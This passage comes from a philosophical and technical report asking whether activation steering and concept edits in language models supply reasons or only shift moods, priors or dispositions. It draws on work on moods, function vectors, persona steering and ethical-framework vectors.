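Moods seem to raise the opposite difficulty, since they influence behaviour but apparently have no content. In *Basic moods*, DeLancey (2006) lists the features philosophers usually ascribe to moods: they have no object, last a long time, have pervasive effects, and have causes rather than reasons. He doubts that these features distinguish moods from emotions, because basic emotions also have them or can appear to.

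Kind (2013), in *The Case Against Representationalism About Moods*, describes one way to defend the claim that moods have no particular object. Although we say that someone is grumpy about losing a football match, the loss may only have caused the mood. The grumpiness may be no more about football than about anything else the person encounters that evening. If so, a thought with a definite content can cause a mood that lacks that content.

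Eric Lormand argued in 1985 that moods have no content. Price sets out two of his arguments, again using Annie as the example. Annie comes home from work in an irritable mood, Bill phones about a work problem, and she snaps at him. Explaining that she snapped because she was angry with him for calling her at home gives her grounds for snapping, whereas explaining that she snapped because she was irritable only cites the regularity that irritable people snap. Lormand's other argument is that anger typically has an object and irritability does not.

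Price finds neither argument decisive. The judgement that it is raining has content, even though it is not about a particular object either. The spider example shows that a state with content can also explain behaviour by a mere regularity. Price thinks moods are states of vigilance. On this view, an apprehensive mood prepares a person for surroundings in which threats are likely, and it can carry information about those surroundings.

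Price's standard for content is low, though. Roughly, a kind of state has content if it normally carries information about some condition and comes from a mechanism whose function is to produce a response to that condition. She accepts that the visual signal that triggers a blink qualifies, and nobody reasons from that signal. So a mood could have content in her sense and still be nothing like a thought.

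Other philosophers and psychologists develop the idea that moods are dispositions. Siemer (2009), in *Mood Experience*, describes them as temporary dispositions to make particular kinds of emotional appraisal. Grzankowski and Textor, in *Moods*, instead describe them as dispositions to have emotions. Their example is John, who has drunk a lot of champagne and finds everything funny. They compare his mood to superglue, which can stick to more or less anything without being *about* the things it sticks to. Even if John sits still in a dark room and nothing strikes him as funny, he is still in that mood.

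Grzankowski and Textor also borrow an observation from the early twentieth-century writer Alexander Shand. An ill-tempered man complains about his dinner, and when the complaint turns out to be baseless, he complains about the people he has met that day. If his mood were the belief that his dinner was bad, it would end once he learned the dinner was fine. Grzankowski and Textor use this example against the theory that an angry mood is anger at the world in general. A man who was already angry at everything would not need to look for things to be angry about. They add that anger at all of humanity can be an ordinary emotion, with a racing heart and shouting, but with an unusually large object.

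Mendelovici argues that moods represent something, though not the whole world. She starts from the claim that fear of a dog represents the dog as scary. A fearful mood has the same emotional quality as that fear, and moods often turn into the corresponding emotions, as when an irritable person becomes irritated at somebody. She concludes that a mood represents the same property as the corresponding emotion but doesn't attribute it to anything, so a fearful mood represents scariness without representing anything as scary.

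Kind grants for the sake of argument that moods always have content, but denies that their content determines how they feel. She imagines a new father rocking his daughter to sleep, whose elation may deepen without the baby or anything else seeming more wonderful to him. She is objecting to a theory of conscious experience, and we can ask how moods affect judgement and behaviour without settling that objection. Cassaghi (2024), in *I Don't Feel like That*, also proposes an account of moods that does not rest on how they feel.

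For the contrast with thoughts, the form of the content matters more. Like "cat" or "ocean" alone, scariness attached to nothing makes no claim, so it cannot serve as a premise. If Mendelovici is right, a mood has content but is still not a thought. If Grzankowski and Textor are right, a mood has no content of its own, though it may produce thoughts that have content.

The contrast is harder to draw if moods represent how things are in general. Mitchell argues in *The intentionality and intelligibility of moods* (2019) that moods present a person's total environment in an evaluative light, and that people experience some moods as rationally intelligible responses to it. Mendelovici herself distinguishes plain sadness from sadness about the world as a whole, which a person might express by saying "Everything's terrible!", a claim that evidence could count against. Some gloom may well be of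 this kind, especially after a run of bad news, but the champagne's effect on John fits this description poorly.

### When a disposition is a belief

Thoughts and dispositions also overlap because believing something may itself be a matter of having dispositions. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that to believe something is to match closely enough a stereotype of tendencies to act, think and feel in certain ways. A woman who believes that a bridge is unsafe tends to take another route, warn her friends and feel surprised when a lorry crosses without trouble. She may still have the belief when she is asleep and thinking of nothing.

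Grzankowski and Textor also count beliefs as dispositions. They distinguish a belief from a judgement, which is an event that may produce a lasting belief. But they hold that a belief, unlike a character trait such as irascibility, has content. If they are right, evidence that steering has changed a model's standing tendency does not rule out that it has given the model something like a belief.

Beliefs and moods still differ in how their tendencies fit together. The effects of a belief depend on what else the person believes and wants. The woman avoids the bridge because she wants to stay alive, but a saboteur with the same belief might direct enemy lorries onto it. The effects of anxiety do not change direction in this way when the person's aims change, so an anxious saboteur is probably just more hesitant.

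Drives are harder to distinguish from thoughts, because they can guide quite intelligent behaviour. A thirsty person looks for water wherever she thinks it is, and if she learns that the well is dry, she tries the river. Her thirst makes her want water, and her beliefs determine where she looks for it. If an intervention made her thirsty, her flexible search would not show that it had also given her a belief about where to find water. To show that the intervention had supplied a thought, we would need to find a premise in her reasoning that came from it.

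### Four tests

The arguments above suggest four working tests for identifying what an intervention has done. They are this report's own, and none of the philosophers discussed here proposes them as a set.

- *Use as a premise*: the agent's conclusions change with its other premises, in the way that the content requires.
- *Specificity*: the effect differs from the effect of a rival content.
- *Breadth*: the same lean appears across unrelated subjects.
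- *Availability*: the agent can report the content, weigh it and reject it.

Breadth is a sign of a mood or another general disposition, while the other three are signs of a thought or a reason. For example, suppose two walkers, Maria and Tom, reach a footbridge and turn back. A ranger has told Maria that the bridge is unsafe. Tom has heard nothing about it, but he has taken a drug that makes him anxious.

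If Maria learns that a school party is approaching from the other side, she will conclude that the children are in danger and try to stop them from crossing. If she learns that the ranger meant a different bridge upstream, she will cross this one and avoid the other. She uses the warning as a premise, combining it with each new fact to decide what to do. Tom can reason about the school party too, but his anxiety gives him no claim to reason from. It may only make him worry more about the children, as he does about most things.

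Tom's anxiety may still produce thoughts. He may look at the planks, decide that they are rotten, and reason from that belief, much as Maria reasons from the warning. To find out what the drug itself did, we would have to remove the thought and see what remains. If an engineer convinced Tom that the planks were sound, he might start worrying about the railing or the weather, just as Shand's ill-tempered man moves on from his dinner.

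To test for specificity, suppose the ranger had said instead that the path back was unsafe and the bridge was fine. This warning is about as alarming as the real one, but Maria would have crossed. Tom's case has no content to replace, and another drug that made him equally anxious would probably have sent him back too. The climber fails this test if any sufficiently frightening thought would have opened his hand. But passing the test does not show that a content works as a thought, since the words "ocean" and "desert" bring different things to mind without either being a premise.

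Testing for breadth requires asking both walkers questions unrelated to bridges, such as how a job interview will go next week or whether a stranger's smile is sincere. The ranger's warning should barely change Maria's answers, but Tom is likely to see these situations as more threatening. Price cites some evidence that a negative mood biases people's estimates of how probable negative events are.

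Beliefs can have broad effects, just as moods can. A woman who comes to believe that everyone is lying to her will change her mind about many subjects, but the changes will depend on what people have told her. Some dispositions are narrow. Grzankowski and Textor discuss anti-French sentiment, a tendency to dislike whatever one takes to be French. They don't count it as a mood, since only French things trigger it, but it isn't a reason to dislike them either. A steering vector whose effects stay within one subject might therefore have produced a prejudice rather than a thought.

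Maria easily passes the test of availability. She can repeat what the ranger said, weigh it against the long walk round, and dismiss it if he admits he was joking. Tom may be able to report his anxiety and even discount it, saying "I'm only nervous because of the pill" before forcing himself to cross, but he is then reasoning from a thought *about* his anxiety. The anxiety itself is not a claim he could reject, and he may still feel it after he has crossed.

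What people say about their reasons is weak evidence unless we also check what they do. Tom may sincerely explain that he turned back because the planks looked rotten, even if he turned before he noticed them. We should therefore also check whether rejecting the content changes the behaviour. The climber may report his thought and be horrified by it, but his horror does not tighten his grip. Conversely, a person might reason from a belief that she cannot put into words. If the thought were unavailable to her, that would not show that she lacked it, but it would be harder to call it her reason, since a reason has to be something she can treat as counting for the act.

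These tests provide evidence about particular cases, but they don't solve Davidson's problem, since they don't define the right way for a thought to cause an act. Researchers can run versions of them on language models. The results may be mixed, as they often are with people. A warning about a bridge makes many walkers nervous as well as better informed. If the ranger tells Maria a week later that workmen have repaired the bridge, she may believe him at once and still hold the railing tightly as she crosses.

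## Does the model reason from what is injected, or only lean toward an answer?

Compared with studying a person, researchers can test more strictly whether a language model uses a piece of information as a premise. They can choose a task whose rules they know completely, change one value inside the model, and work out in advance what follows from the new value.

Suppose a model is tracking whether a count is even or odd. The count is even, and an experimenter edits the model's activations to try to make the model treat it as odd. The next instruction is to add either one or two.

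| Next step | No edit | Model works from "odd" | Push toward the word "odd" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one | odd | even | odd |
| Add two | even | odd | odd |

After "add two", a model edited to represent "odd" should answer "odd" whether it reasons from the edit or only leans toward that answer. The two explanations predict different answers only after "add one", when a model reasoning from "odd" should answer "even". Most demonstrations of steering are like the "add two" test. For example, an experimenter adds a wedding vector and counts the completions that mention weddings, which both explanations predict.

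### Editing one part of a running state

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran this kind of test on a harder task. The model reads a list of moves and writes down the state after each one. Each state has one of four regions and one of two phases. The region depends only on which moves have occurred, but the phase also depends on their order, so the model has to follow the sequence to get the phase right.

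One version of the task, Q8, uses the quaternions, a number system in which i × j = k but j × i = −k. The region corresponds to 1, i, j or k, and the phase to the plus or minus sign. If the current state is i, multiplying by i gives −1 and multiplying by −i gives +1. If an edit changes the current state to −i, both results change sign. The other version, D8, uses the symmetries of a square, where order also matters because turning a square and then flipping it gives a different result from flipping it first.

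Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a fairly small open model, to write out every intermediate state. They gave it a correct record up to the current state and edited the activation at the token for the current phase, leaving the visible letter unchanged. As in ordinary steering, they used a difference of means, in this case between the desired and actual states, but they kept only the part that lay in 16 chosen dimensions out of 3,584.

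After an edit to the 16 chosen dimensions, the next phase agreed with the edited state 80% of the time in Q8 and 91% in D8. Editing random dimensions, or dimensions outside those 16, gave about 2% agreement because the model kept working from the original state. Replacing the whole activation worked no better than the small edit, and editing just one dimension was enough in Q8 and two in D8.

The edit could also have produced this result by supplying the next answer rather than a new current state. To check, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state fixed and changed the next move, for example from "add two" to "add one". The phase that fitted the actual move was more common than the phase that fitted the alternative move by 57 percentage points in Q8 and 68 in D8, whereas a constant push toward one letter would have produced no gap.

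They also considered whether the mean activations might carry traces of what usually comes next. In another control, they copied the activation from a single real occurrence of the desired state in a different sequence, choosing one where the next phase had been the opposite of what the current move required. The model followed the current move in 80% of the Q8 cases and 90% of the D8 cases, and repeated the old continuation in the rest.

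The results held in Mistral-7B, a model from a different family. Agreement with the edited state was 93% in Q8 and 94% in D8, and the gaps in both controls were between 84 and 89 points. When the Qwen model wrote its own record instead of continuing a supplied one, the edit still affected later steps. In D8, each of the next three states followed the edited branch about 86% of the time, and the final answer followed it 85% of the time. The effect was weaker in Q8, where agreement at the next step was 66%, below the 70% the researchers had set in advance as their criterion for success.

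These controls are good evidence that the model computes from the edited value, but the phase has only two values, so following the edited state always means giving the opposite of the original answer. An edit that just reversed whatever phase came next would also pass every control. The difference may matter little here, since changing the sign only reverses later phases in this task. Editing something with more possible values would still be a better test.

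The need for fine-tuning is a more serious limit. Shih and colleagues made the same edit in the original model and in a version fine-tuned on the same sequences with only the final answers, and both stayed at chance. A probe could read the current phase perfectly from both models' activations, as expected at the token that spells it out, but neither model computed the next phase from it. The edit could supply a premise only because training had taught the model to use the value at that place.

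### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

Some models use edited values this way without such training. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes experiments on its Claude models. For each word, the researchers found a direction that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. They could then swap two words inside the model by exchanging the activation's values along their two directions, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

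One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps made the appropriate new answer the model's top answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Simply reversing the model's answer can't explain these successes, because many answers are possible and only one fits the new animal or country.

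The concept "ant" is not a claim by itself, but the prompt supplies the rest of one. When "ant" replaces the animal that spins webs, the model answers as if that animal were an ant, and gives it six legs instead of eight. That the animal is an ant is a thought in the sense used here, though a false one. An injected concept can therefore change a premise if the model's current task already has a place for it. An ocean vector added while the model is discussing tax returns may have no such place.

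The researchers also tried the same swap with different questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes swapping "France" for "China" when Claude was asked about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. Claude answered "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". The researchers did not have to build a separate vector for each answer.

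The swap was less successful in a broader test with 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and number words. It put the appropriate answer first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred where the direction for the original concept was only weakly active before the swap. If the model represented the number in some other way, swapping the two word directions would not have changed the value it was using.

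Swapping "spider" for "ant" might only push the model toward an answer, if the "spider" direction contains a little of the answer "8" and the "ant" direction a little of "6". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers. If the concept swap had worked through a hidden answer, both swaps should have started to work at the same depth.

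*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, reports that the core claims replicated on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer considers another explanation, in which a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" and arrive at Paris without ever settling on France. The reviewer doubts this because of the difference in depth, but on some of the Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the country.

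Even if that explanation were right, the model would pass the premise test, because its answer would depend on both the swapped content and the question. The inference would be very simple, closer to looking something up in a table than to working through an argument. The test can show that the model uses the content as a premise, but not how much reasoning it does to get from that premise to the conclusion.

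Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, found a similar effect in Qwen2.5-7B with different methods. The prompts named a city and asked for the capital of its country, without naming the country. Merin replaced the part of the activation that encoded the country with the corresponding part from another prompt. This changed the answer to the other country's capital 79 percentage points more often than replacing a random part did.

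The effect of the edit depended heavily on its location. At the last token of the prompt, a probe could identify the country with 92–100% accuracy in the later layers, but replacing even the whole activation there had no effect on the answer, so the model wasn't using the information at that point. A vector injected in such a place might be easy to detect and still contribute nothing to the model's reasoning.

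Whether the model reasons from an injected concept also depends on the task. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model said the passage was in French when asked, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

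Edits can also change an answer without giving the model the intended premise. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes edits to models that process images as well as text. In one case, the researchers changed the internal representation of a country from Denmark to Jamaica. The model had been giving "CPH", the code for Copenhagen's airport, and should have switched to "KIN", for Kingston, but it gave "SIN", for Singapore. Anyone who checked only whether the answer had changed would have counted the edit as a success.

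### Function vectors

These edits all replace one value with another, whereas ordinary steering adds a vector, often a much larger one, to the existing value. Shih and colleagues studied ordinary steering using function vectors, which are steering vectors that make a model perform a task such as translating English into Spanish.

To build one, they wrote prompts with ten worked examples followed by a query. They also made versions with the examples' outputs shuffled, so that "dog" might be paired with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". They looked for the attention heads whose outputs did most to restore correct behaviour when inserted into the shuffled prompts, and averaged those outputs over 45 correct prompts. The resulting vector can make the model translate correctly despite the misleading examples.

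They first built a function vector for Q8, the quaternion task. It produced the desired next phase in 64% of new examples, not far below the direct edit's 80%. But inside the model, it caused a change 2.2 times as large, and only 6–13% of that change, by squared length, lay in the direct edit's 16 dimensions. Later layers might still have converted this change into the same state, so the two interventions may have worked the same way, but their similar answers are poor evidence that they did.

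Shih and colleagues then studied two ordinary language tasks, putting verbs into the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. A function vector may work because it recreates the activation the model would have had if the examples had been correct. If so, copying that activation from a correct prompt into the shuffled one, at the layer where they add the vector, should also work, as should adding the function vector scaled to the size of the natural difference between the two prompts' activations.

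Neither did. The table shows how much each change shifted the model toward the correct answer over a chosen wrong one, measured in log-probability. The researchers defined 100% as the gain from copying the correct prompt's activations at every later layer, which made the model prefer the correct answer on all 64 test prompts.

| Change to the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
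| Correct activation copied at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Function vector at its usual size | 54% | 82% |
| Another task's function vector, equally large | 67% | −3% |
| Random direction, equally large | 18% | −32% |

At its usual size, the function vector was 77 times as large as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. The other large vectors did not help in Llama, so size alone doesn't explain the function vector's effect. In Qwen, however, a vector for a different task worked at least as well as the right one, so the effect fails the test of specificity. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the vector specified which task to perform.

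In another experiment, closer to the premise test, Shih and colleagues used two arbitrary labels for the answers, and the prompt set which label stood for the correct one. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment 93% of the time and Llama 70%. If the function vector had supplied something like "choose the correct answer", its effect should have moved to the other label when the assignment changed. It did not, and part of it stayed with the same label throughout. That part behaved like a push toward the word "odd", which is the same whether the next step is to add one or two.

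They also added function vectors at one layer and subtracted them at a later one. In all fourteen cases they tested, subtracting the vector removed the task-specific effect unless they did it late in the network. If the layers in between had taken in the vector's content and formed their own record of the task, the effect should have survived the subtraction, so the behaviour depended on the vector's continued presence.

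This evidence casts doubt on whether these function vectors supply premises, but it is narrow. The comparison with natural activations covers one task and one layer in each model, which the researchers chose because steering worked well there. They copied the correct activation only at the prompt's last token, so they may have missed a natural representation of the task that is spread over several tokens or layers. Translation also has no equivalent of a next move with a known result, so they could not repeat the full test that the Q8 and D8 edits passed.

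### Steering as a change in prior belief

Steering might also make a model lean toward an answer by changing the probability the model assigns to something. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose that examples in a prompt act as evidence, while steering changes the model's prior, meaning the probability it assigns before any evidence.

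Their main experiments used five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer yes or no to whether a given statement was something it would say. Before the question, they placed up to 128 similar questions, all answered as someone with one of these personas would. They also built a steering vector for each persona, using a difference of means, and added it at various strengths.

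Their model is easiest to state in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of a claim and that of its denial. Log-odds of 0 mean that the two are equally likely, and log-odds of −4 correspond to a probability of about 2%. Under Bayes' rule, log-odds after seeing evidence are the log-odds beforehand plus the weight of the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues add a term for steering (the letters here differ slightly from theirs, so that α can still stand for strength):

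log-odds of the persona = b + aα + γNᵏ

Here b is the starting point, N is the number of examples, and a is the effect of one unit of steering strength. The numbers γ and k set the weight of the examples. Since k is less than 1, each new example counts for less than the one before.

The steering term follows from the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose the log-odds of the persona equal w·h plus a constant, where h is the activation and w is some direction. Steering adds αv to h, which raises the log-odds by α(w·v). That amount doesn't depend on h, so it is the same for every prompt. Bigelow and colleagues therefore treat steering as a change in the prior rather than in the evidence, which depends on what the prompt contains.

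The formula fits their data closely. For each persona, they estimated a, b, γ and k from average answers at 29 steering strengths and 25 numbers of examples, then predicted the results for strengths they had left out. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98. It was 0.98 in Qwen-2.5-7B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B. The formula also predicted how many examples it takes for answers that fit the persona to become more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B.

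In a simplified case, suppose the log-odds start at −4 and each example adds 1. The model then needs four examples to reach even odds. If steering adds 2, the log-odds start at −2 and the model needs only two examples.

| Examples | Without steering | With steering of +2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 (2%) | −2 (12%) |
| 2 | −2 (12%) | 0 (50%) |
| 4 | 0 (50%) | +2 (88%) |

The same steering raises the probability by about 10 percentage points with no examples and by 38 with two. A vector that seems harmless on a short prompt may therefore have a large effect on a longer one.

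Steering can replace more examples when each new example adds less than the one before. If N examples add 2√N instead of N, the unsteered model still needs four, because 2√4 = 4, but with steering of +2 it needs only one.

The fit describes only averages over 100 random sets of examples, not individual answers, and it requires four separate numbers for each persona. For traits the model already tended to display, such as an interest in science, the correlation was lower, at 0.87. In some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

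### A reason, a bias or neither?

Bigelow and colleagues call the quantity in their formula a belief, but they measure it by how likely the model is to give the answer that fits the persona. A disposition to answer like a psychopath could produce the same curve without any belief. A push toward one word could not explain the curve, since the fitting answer is "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half. Even if steering changes only a disposition, the model still has to work out which answer suits the persona.

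A belief about the persona should also support other conclusions. Researchers could test this by asking the steered model to step out of the conversation and advise a stranger on whether to lend money to the person who had been answering. If steering had made the model more confident that this person was a psychopath, it should advise against the loan, but if it had only acquired a psychopath's way of answering, it might well recommend the loan. This question would serve the same purpose as "add one" in the even-or-odd test, because the two explanations predict different answers. The formula's good fit does not settle which explanation is right.

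Even if steering changes a belief, it may not have supplied a reason for it. We can't use the formula to tell a new prior from new evidence. Suppose a witness's testimony adds 2 to a juror's log-odds that the defendant is guilty. Another juror doesn't hear the witness but starts the trial with log-odds 2 higher than the first juror's were. Both now need the same amount of further evidence to convict.

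If someone discredits the witness, the juror who relied on the testimony can take the 2 points off again, but the other juror has no testimony to reject. The steered model is like the second juror. Nothing in its prompt corresponds to the added 2, so even a perfect reasoner with only the prompt would not know there was anything to correct. A shifted prior is therefore not a reason in the sense used here, because it gives the model nothing it can treat as counting for the persona.

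Whether the shift is a bias depends on what the prior should have been. One doctor may start out suspecting malaria because it is common in the region, and another because a bad night has left her gloomy. They could start with the same log-odds and need the same number of tests to diagnose it, but only the first can cite local figures to support her suspicion. Steering is more like the bad night, because it shifts the prior without giving the model a reason. The shift could still make the model more accurate if the original prior was too low, just as a drug might give James, the judge with a racial aversion, a fairer starting point without giving him any argument about the defendant.

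A model with a shifted prior can also keep responding to evidence. In the formula, each example adds as much to the log-odds after steering as before, so enough evidence could in principle outweigh any shift. The persona experiments support only part of this, because all the examples favoured the persona. They did not test whether contrary examples would count just as much in a steered model.

At very large steering strengths, the answers drifted toward 50% even after long runs of examples. A stronger prior in favour of the persona would have pushed them toward 100%, so steering at these strengths was no longer acting as a change in the prior.

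## Can a vector supply one particular reason?

A steering vector can change an answer without activating the concept it is named for. When Shih and colleagues tried to make Qwen put verbs into the past tense, a vector for a different task helped at least as much as the past-tense vector. This problem is harder to spot with reasons than with tasks, because quite different reasons can support the same conclusion.

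Kantian deontology judges an act by the rule it follows, and act utilitarianism judges it by the welfare it produces. Xu and Sun (2026) point out in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* that a Kantian and a utilitarian may both refuse to deceive a friend. The Kantian refuses because deception treats the friend merely as a means, and the utilitarian because the lie would reduce welfare overall. They would disagree if the lie could save a life, but in the ordinary case only their reasons differ.

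Recording only the verdict would miss this difference. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) imagine two models that both conclude that a doctor may break confidentiality to prevent harm. One weighs consequences throughout, while the other moves from duty to character and then to costs and benefits. Such mixing was common when they had GPT-5 and two open models with about 70 billion parameters reason in four steps. Another model scored the answers, and by its scores the dominant ethical framework changed at 55–58% of the transitions between steps.

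A vector that supplied the Kantian's reason should therefore make a model's answers more Kantian without also making them more utilitarian, which requires more than making the model talk about ethics.

### The rival vector as a control

Xu and Sun built a vector for each ethical framework by subtracting the model's activations under a neutral instruction from its activations under a framework instruction. The neutral instruction asked for a decision and a concise explanation of the reasons for it. The framework instruction asked for the same thing but named and defined a particular framework to use. The vector therefore contains both the request to use some ethical framework and the choice of which one, but the label "Kantian" describes only the choice.

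Researchers often compare a vector with random ones, but this can't separate the two ingredients. For example, *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared an anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B with 320 random directions, adjusting the strengths so that each disturbed unrelated text by about the same amount. The anti-sycophancy vector had a larger average effect than any of the random directions. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to any given vector, so it contains very little of either ingredient.

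They also built 320 vectors by the same subtraction, but chose at random which prompt in each pair to subtract from the other. Four of these had a larger effect than the original vector, and all four pointed in a similar direction to it, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. A vector can evidently work well by pointing in much the same direction as the one a researcher has named.

Xu and Sun therefore use the rival framework's vector as the control, in what they call the competing-target test. An evaluator model, Qwen3.5-27B, gives every answer a Kantian score and a utilitarian score. Each score is the sum of three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, divided by six to give a value from 0 to 1. The ratings cover the standard the answer uses, how it applies that standard to the situation, and how well that application supports the conclusion. An answer that only mentions Kant gets no credit for applying his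 theory.

Two quantities follow from the scores:

selectivity = (change in the target's score) − (change in the rival's score)

specificity = (target's score with the target's vector) − (target's score with the rival's vector)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that steering has these effects:

| | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kantian vector | 0.70 | 0.65 |
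| Utilitarian vector | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The Kantian vector raises the Kantian score by 0.20, but it also raises the utilitarian score by 0.15, so its selectivity is only 0.05. The utilitarian vector raises the Kantian score almost as much as the Kantian vector does, so the specificity for the Kantian target is 0.70 − 0.68 = 0.02. The specificity for the utilitarian target is 0.66 − 0.65 = 0.01, and the average is 0.015.

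Xu and Sun decided in advance that a useful vector should gain at least 1/12, or about 0.083, which is half a point on the evaluator's six-point scale. The test is whether the upper 95% confidence bound on the average specificity is below 1/12, because an experiment that is too small could fail to detect a difference between two vectors even if they aren't equivalent.

### Prompts separate the frameworks, but the vectors do not

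The experiments used three open models: Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. Xu and Sun took dilemmas from two public collections, computed the vectors from 64 dilemmas and first tested them on eight others. They tried three ways of computing a vector, each at two positive strengths, and all six combinations fell below the margin in every model.

They then repeated their main version, the difference of means at the larger strength, on 24 more dilemmas. The table gives the results for all 32. The prompt in the first row simply named the framework to apply.

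| | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average specificity of prompts | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Average specificity of vectors | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Upper bound for vectors | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Pairs of vectors giving identical answers | 5% | 8% | 33% |

Prompting raised the score of the requested framework and lowered the other's. On the first eight dilemmas, the effects of the Kantian and utilitarian vectors on each score differed by at most a few hundredths of a point.

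The identical answers are useful evidence because they don't depend on the evaluator. No judge could rate one of two identical texts as more Kantian, and the models always chose the most probable next token, so randomness could not hide a difference between the vectors. At the smaller strength, the share of identical pairs on the first eight dilemmas was 20% in Llama, 19% in OLMo and 59% in Qwen. Nearly all the identical answers from Llama and OLMo differed from the unsteered answer, so the two vectors had changed it in the same way. Most of Qwen's matched the unsteered answer, so its vectors were often interchangeable only because neither had any effect.

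In one dilemma, a teacher who suspects a student of cheating can follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. Without steering, OLMo chose the policy, citing honesty, the risk of harming an innocent student, and due process. The evaluator gave this answer 0.83 for both frameworks. Under the Kantian prompt, the model made the same choice but argued that nobody could will falsifying evidence as a universal rule, and its utilitarian score fell to 0. With either vector, the answer differed from the unsteered one only in a few phrases near the end, and both scores stayed at 0.83.

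Weak steering might explain part of this. Even the larger strength was between a sixth and a half of the vector's natural size, which is the size of the average change the framework instruction made to the activation. Xu and Sun later added difference-of-means vectors at twice their natural size. The average specificity rose to 0.14 in OLMo, about a sixth of what prompting achieved, but the quality of the answers suffered. It was 0.06 in Llama and 0.05 in Qwen, where the test was inconclusive. Even in OLMo, both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, and the Kantian vector lowered it more.

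### What the two vectors share

The geometry of the vectors accounts for much of their similarity. Any two vectors can be split into a shared part and a part that separates them:

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

Here v_K is the Kantian vector and v_U the utilitarian one, so s is their average and d is half their difference. If both vectors have length r and the cosine of the angle between them is c, the squared length of d is r²(1 − c)/2. The length of d as a fraction of either vector's length is therefore

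ρ = √((1 − c)/2)

For c = 0.875, this gives ρ = √(0.125/2) = 0.25, so the separating part, d, is a quarter as long as the vector. When the vectors have equal length, s and d are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to the vector's squared length, and d accounts for 0.25², or about 6%, of it. In two dimensions, the vectors would be roughly (0.97, 0.25) and (0.97, −0.25). Adding either one mostly moves the activation along the first coordinate.

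The actual cosines were close to this example, at 0.90 in Llama and Qwen and 0.85 in OLMo, so d accounts for 5–8% of the squared length. If steering effects are proportional to steering strength, a matched pair's average specificity is ρ times the selectivity of an equally strong edit along d alone. At a cosine of 0.875, ρ is 0.25, so using the full vectors would lose three quarters of that selectivity.

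To find out what s represents, Xu and Sun also recorded activations when they asked the model to apply an unspecified ethical framework, and when they added a non-moral paragraph as long as the framework definitions. At every layer, s was closer to the general ethical request than to the filler paragraph. Virtue ethics and two theories based on agreement between people shared s too. A request for an economic or legal perspective was also similar to s (a cosine of about 0.7), so s may not be specifically ethical.

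The shared part seems to work like a teacher's note to "justify your answer", which gets more reasons from a student without supplying one. It resembles a request to reason from some standpoint, but the model has to produce the reasons itself, and they are much the same whichever framework the vector is named after.

The comparison is imperfect because the shared part is not neutral. Adding it alone moved answers toward the Kantian framework by between a seventh and a third of prompting's selectivity. Random vectors of the same size also moved answers that way, by about a tenth of prompting's selectivity, because they lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one. The shared part's effect was clearly larger than the random vectors' effect only in OLMo.

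### Optimism and pessimism

The competing-target test would prove little if no steering vector could pass it. Xu and Sun therefore used the same subtraction to build vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone. The cosine between the two vectors was only 0.2 to 0.5, so by the formula above, 25–40% of their squared length separates them.

At twice their natural size, the tone vectors had an average specificity of 0.28 in Llama, 0.22 in OLMo and 0.28 in Qwen, all well above 1/12. This was a quarter to four tenths of the effect of asking for the tone in the prompt. A second evaluator, Claude Opus 4.6, also scored all three pairs above the margin. Each vector moved answers toward its own tone, so neither the subtraction nor using a single layer prevents a vector from being specific.

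One pair of tones and one pair of reasons are thin support for concluding that steering can change a model's manner but not its reasons. The pairs also aren't equivalent. Optimism and pessimism are opposites, so an answer that becomes more optimistic will usually become less pessimistic, but an answer can easily appeal to both duty and welfare, as OLMo's did in the cheating case. A fairer test would use two reasons that exclude each other, or two tones that can occur together.

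### Copying what the prompt does

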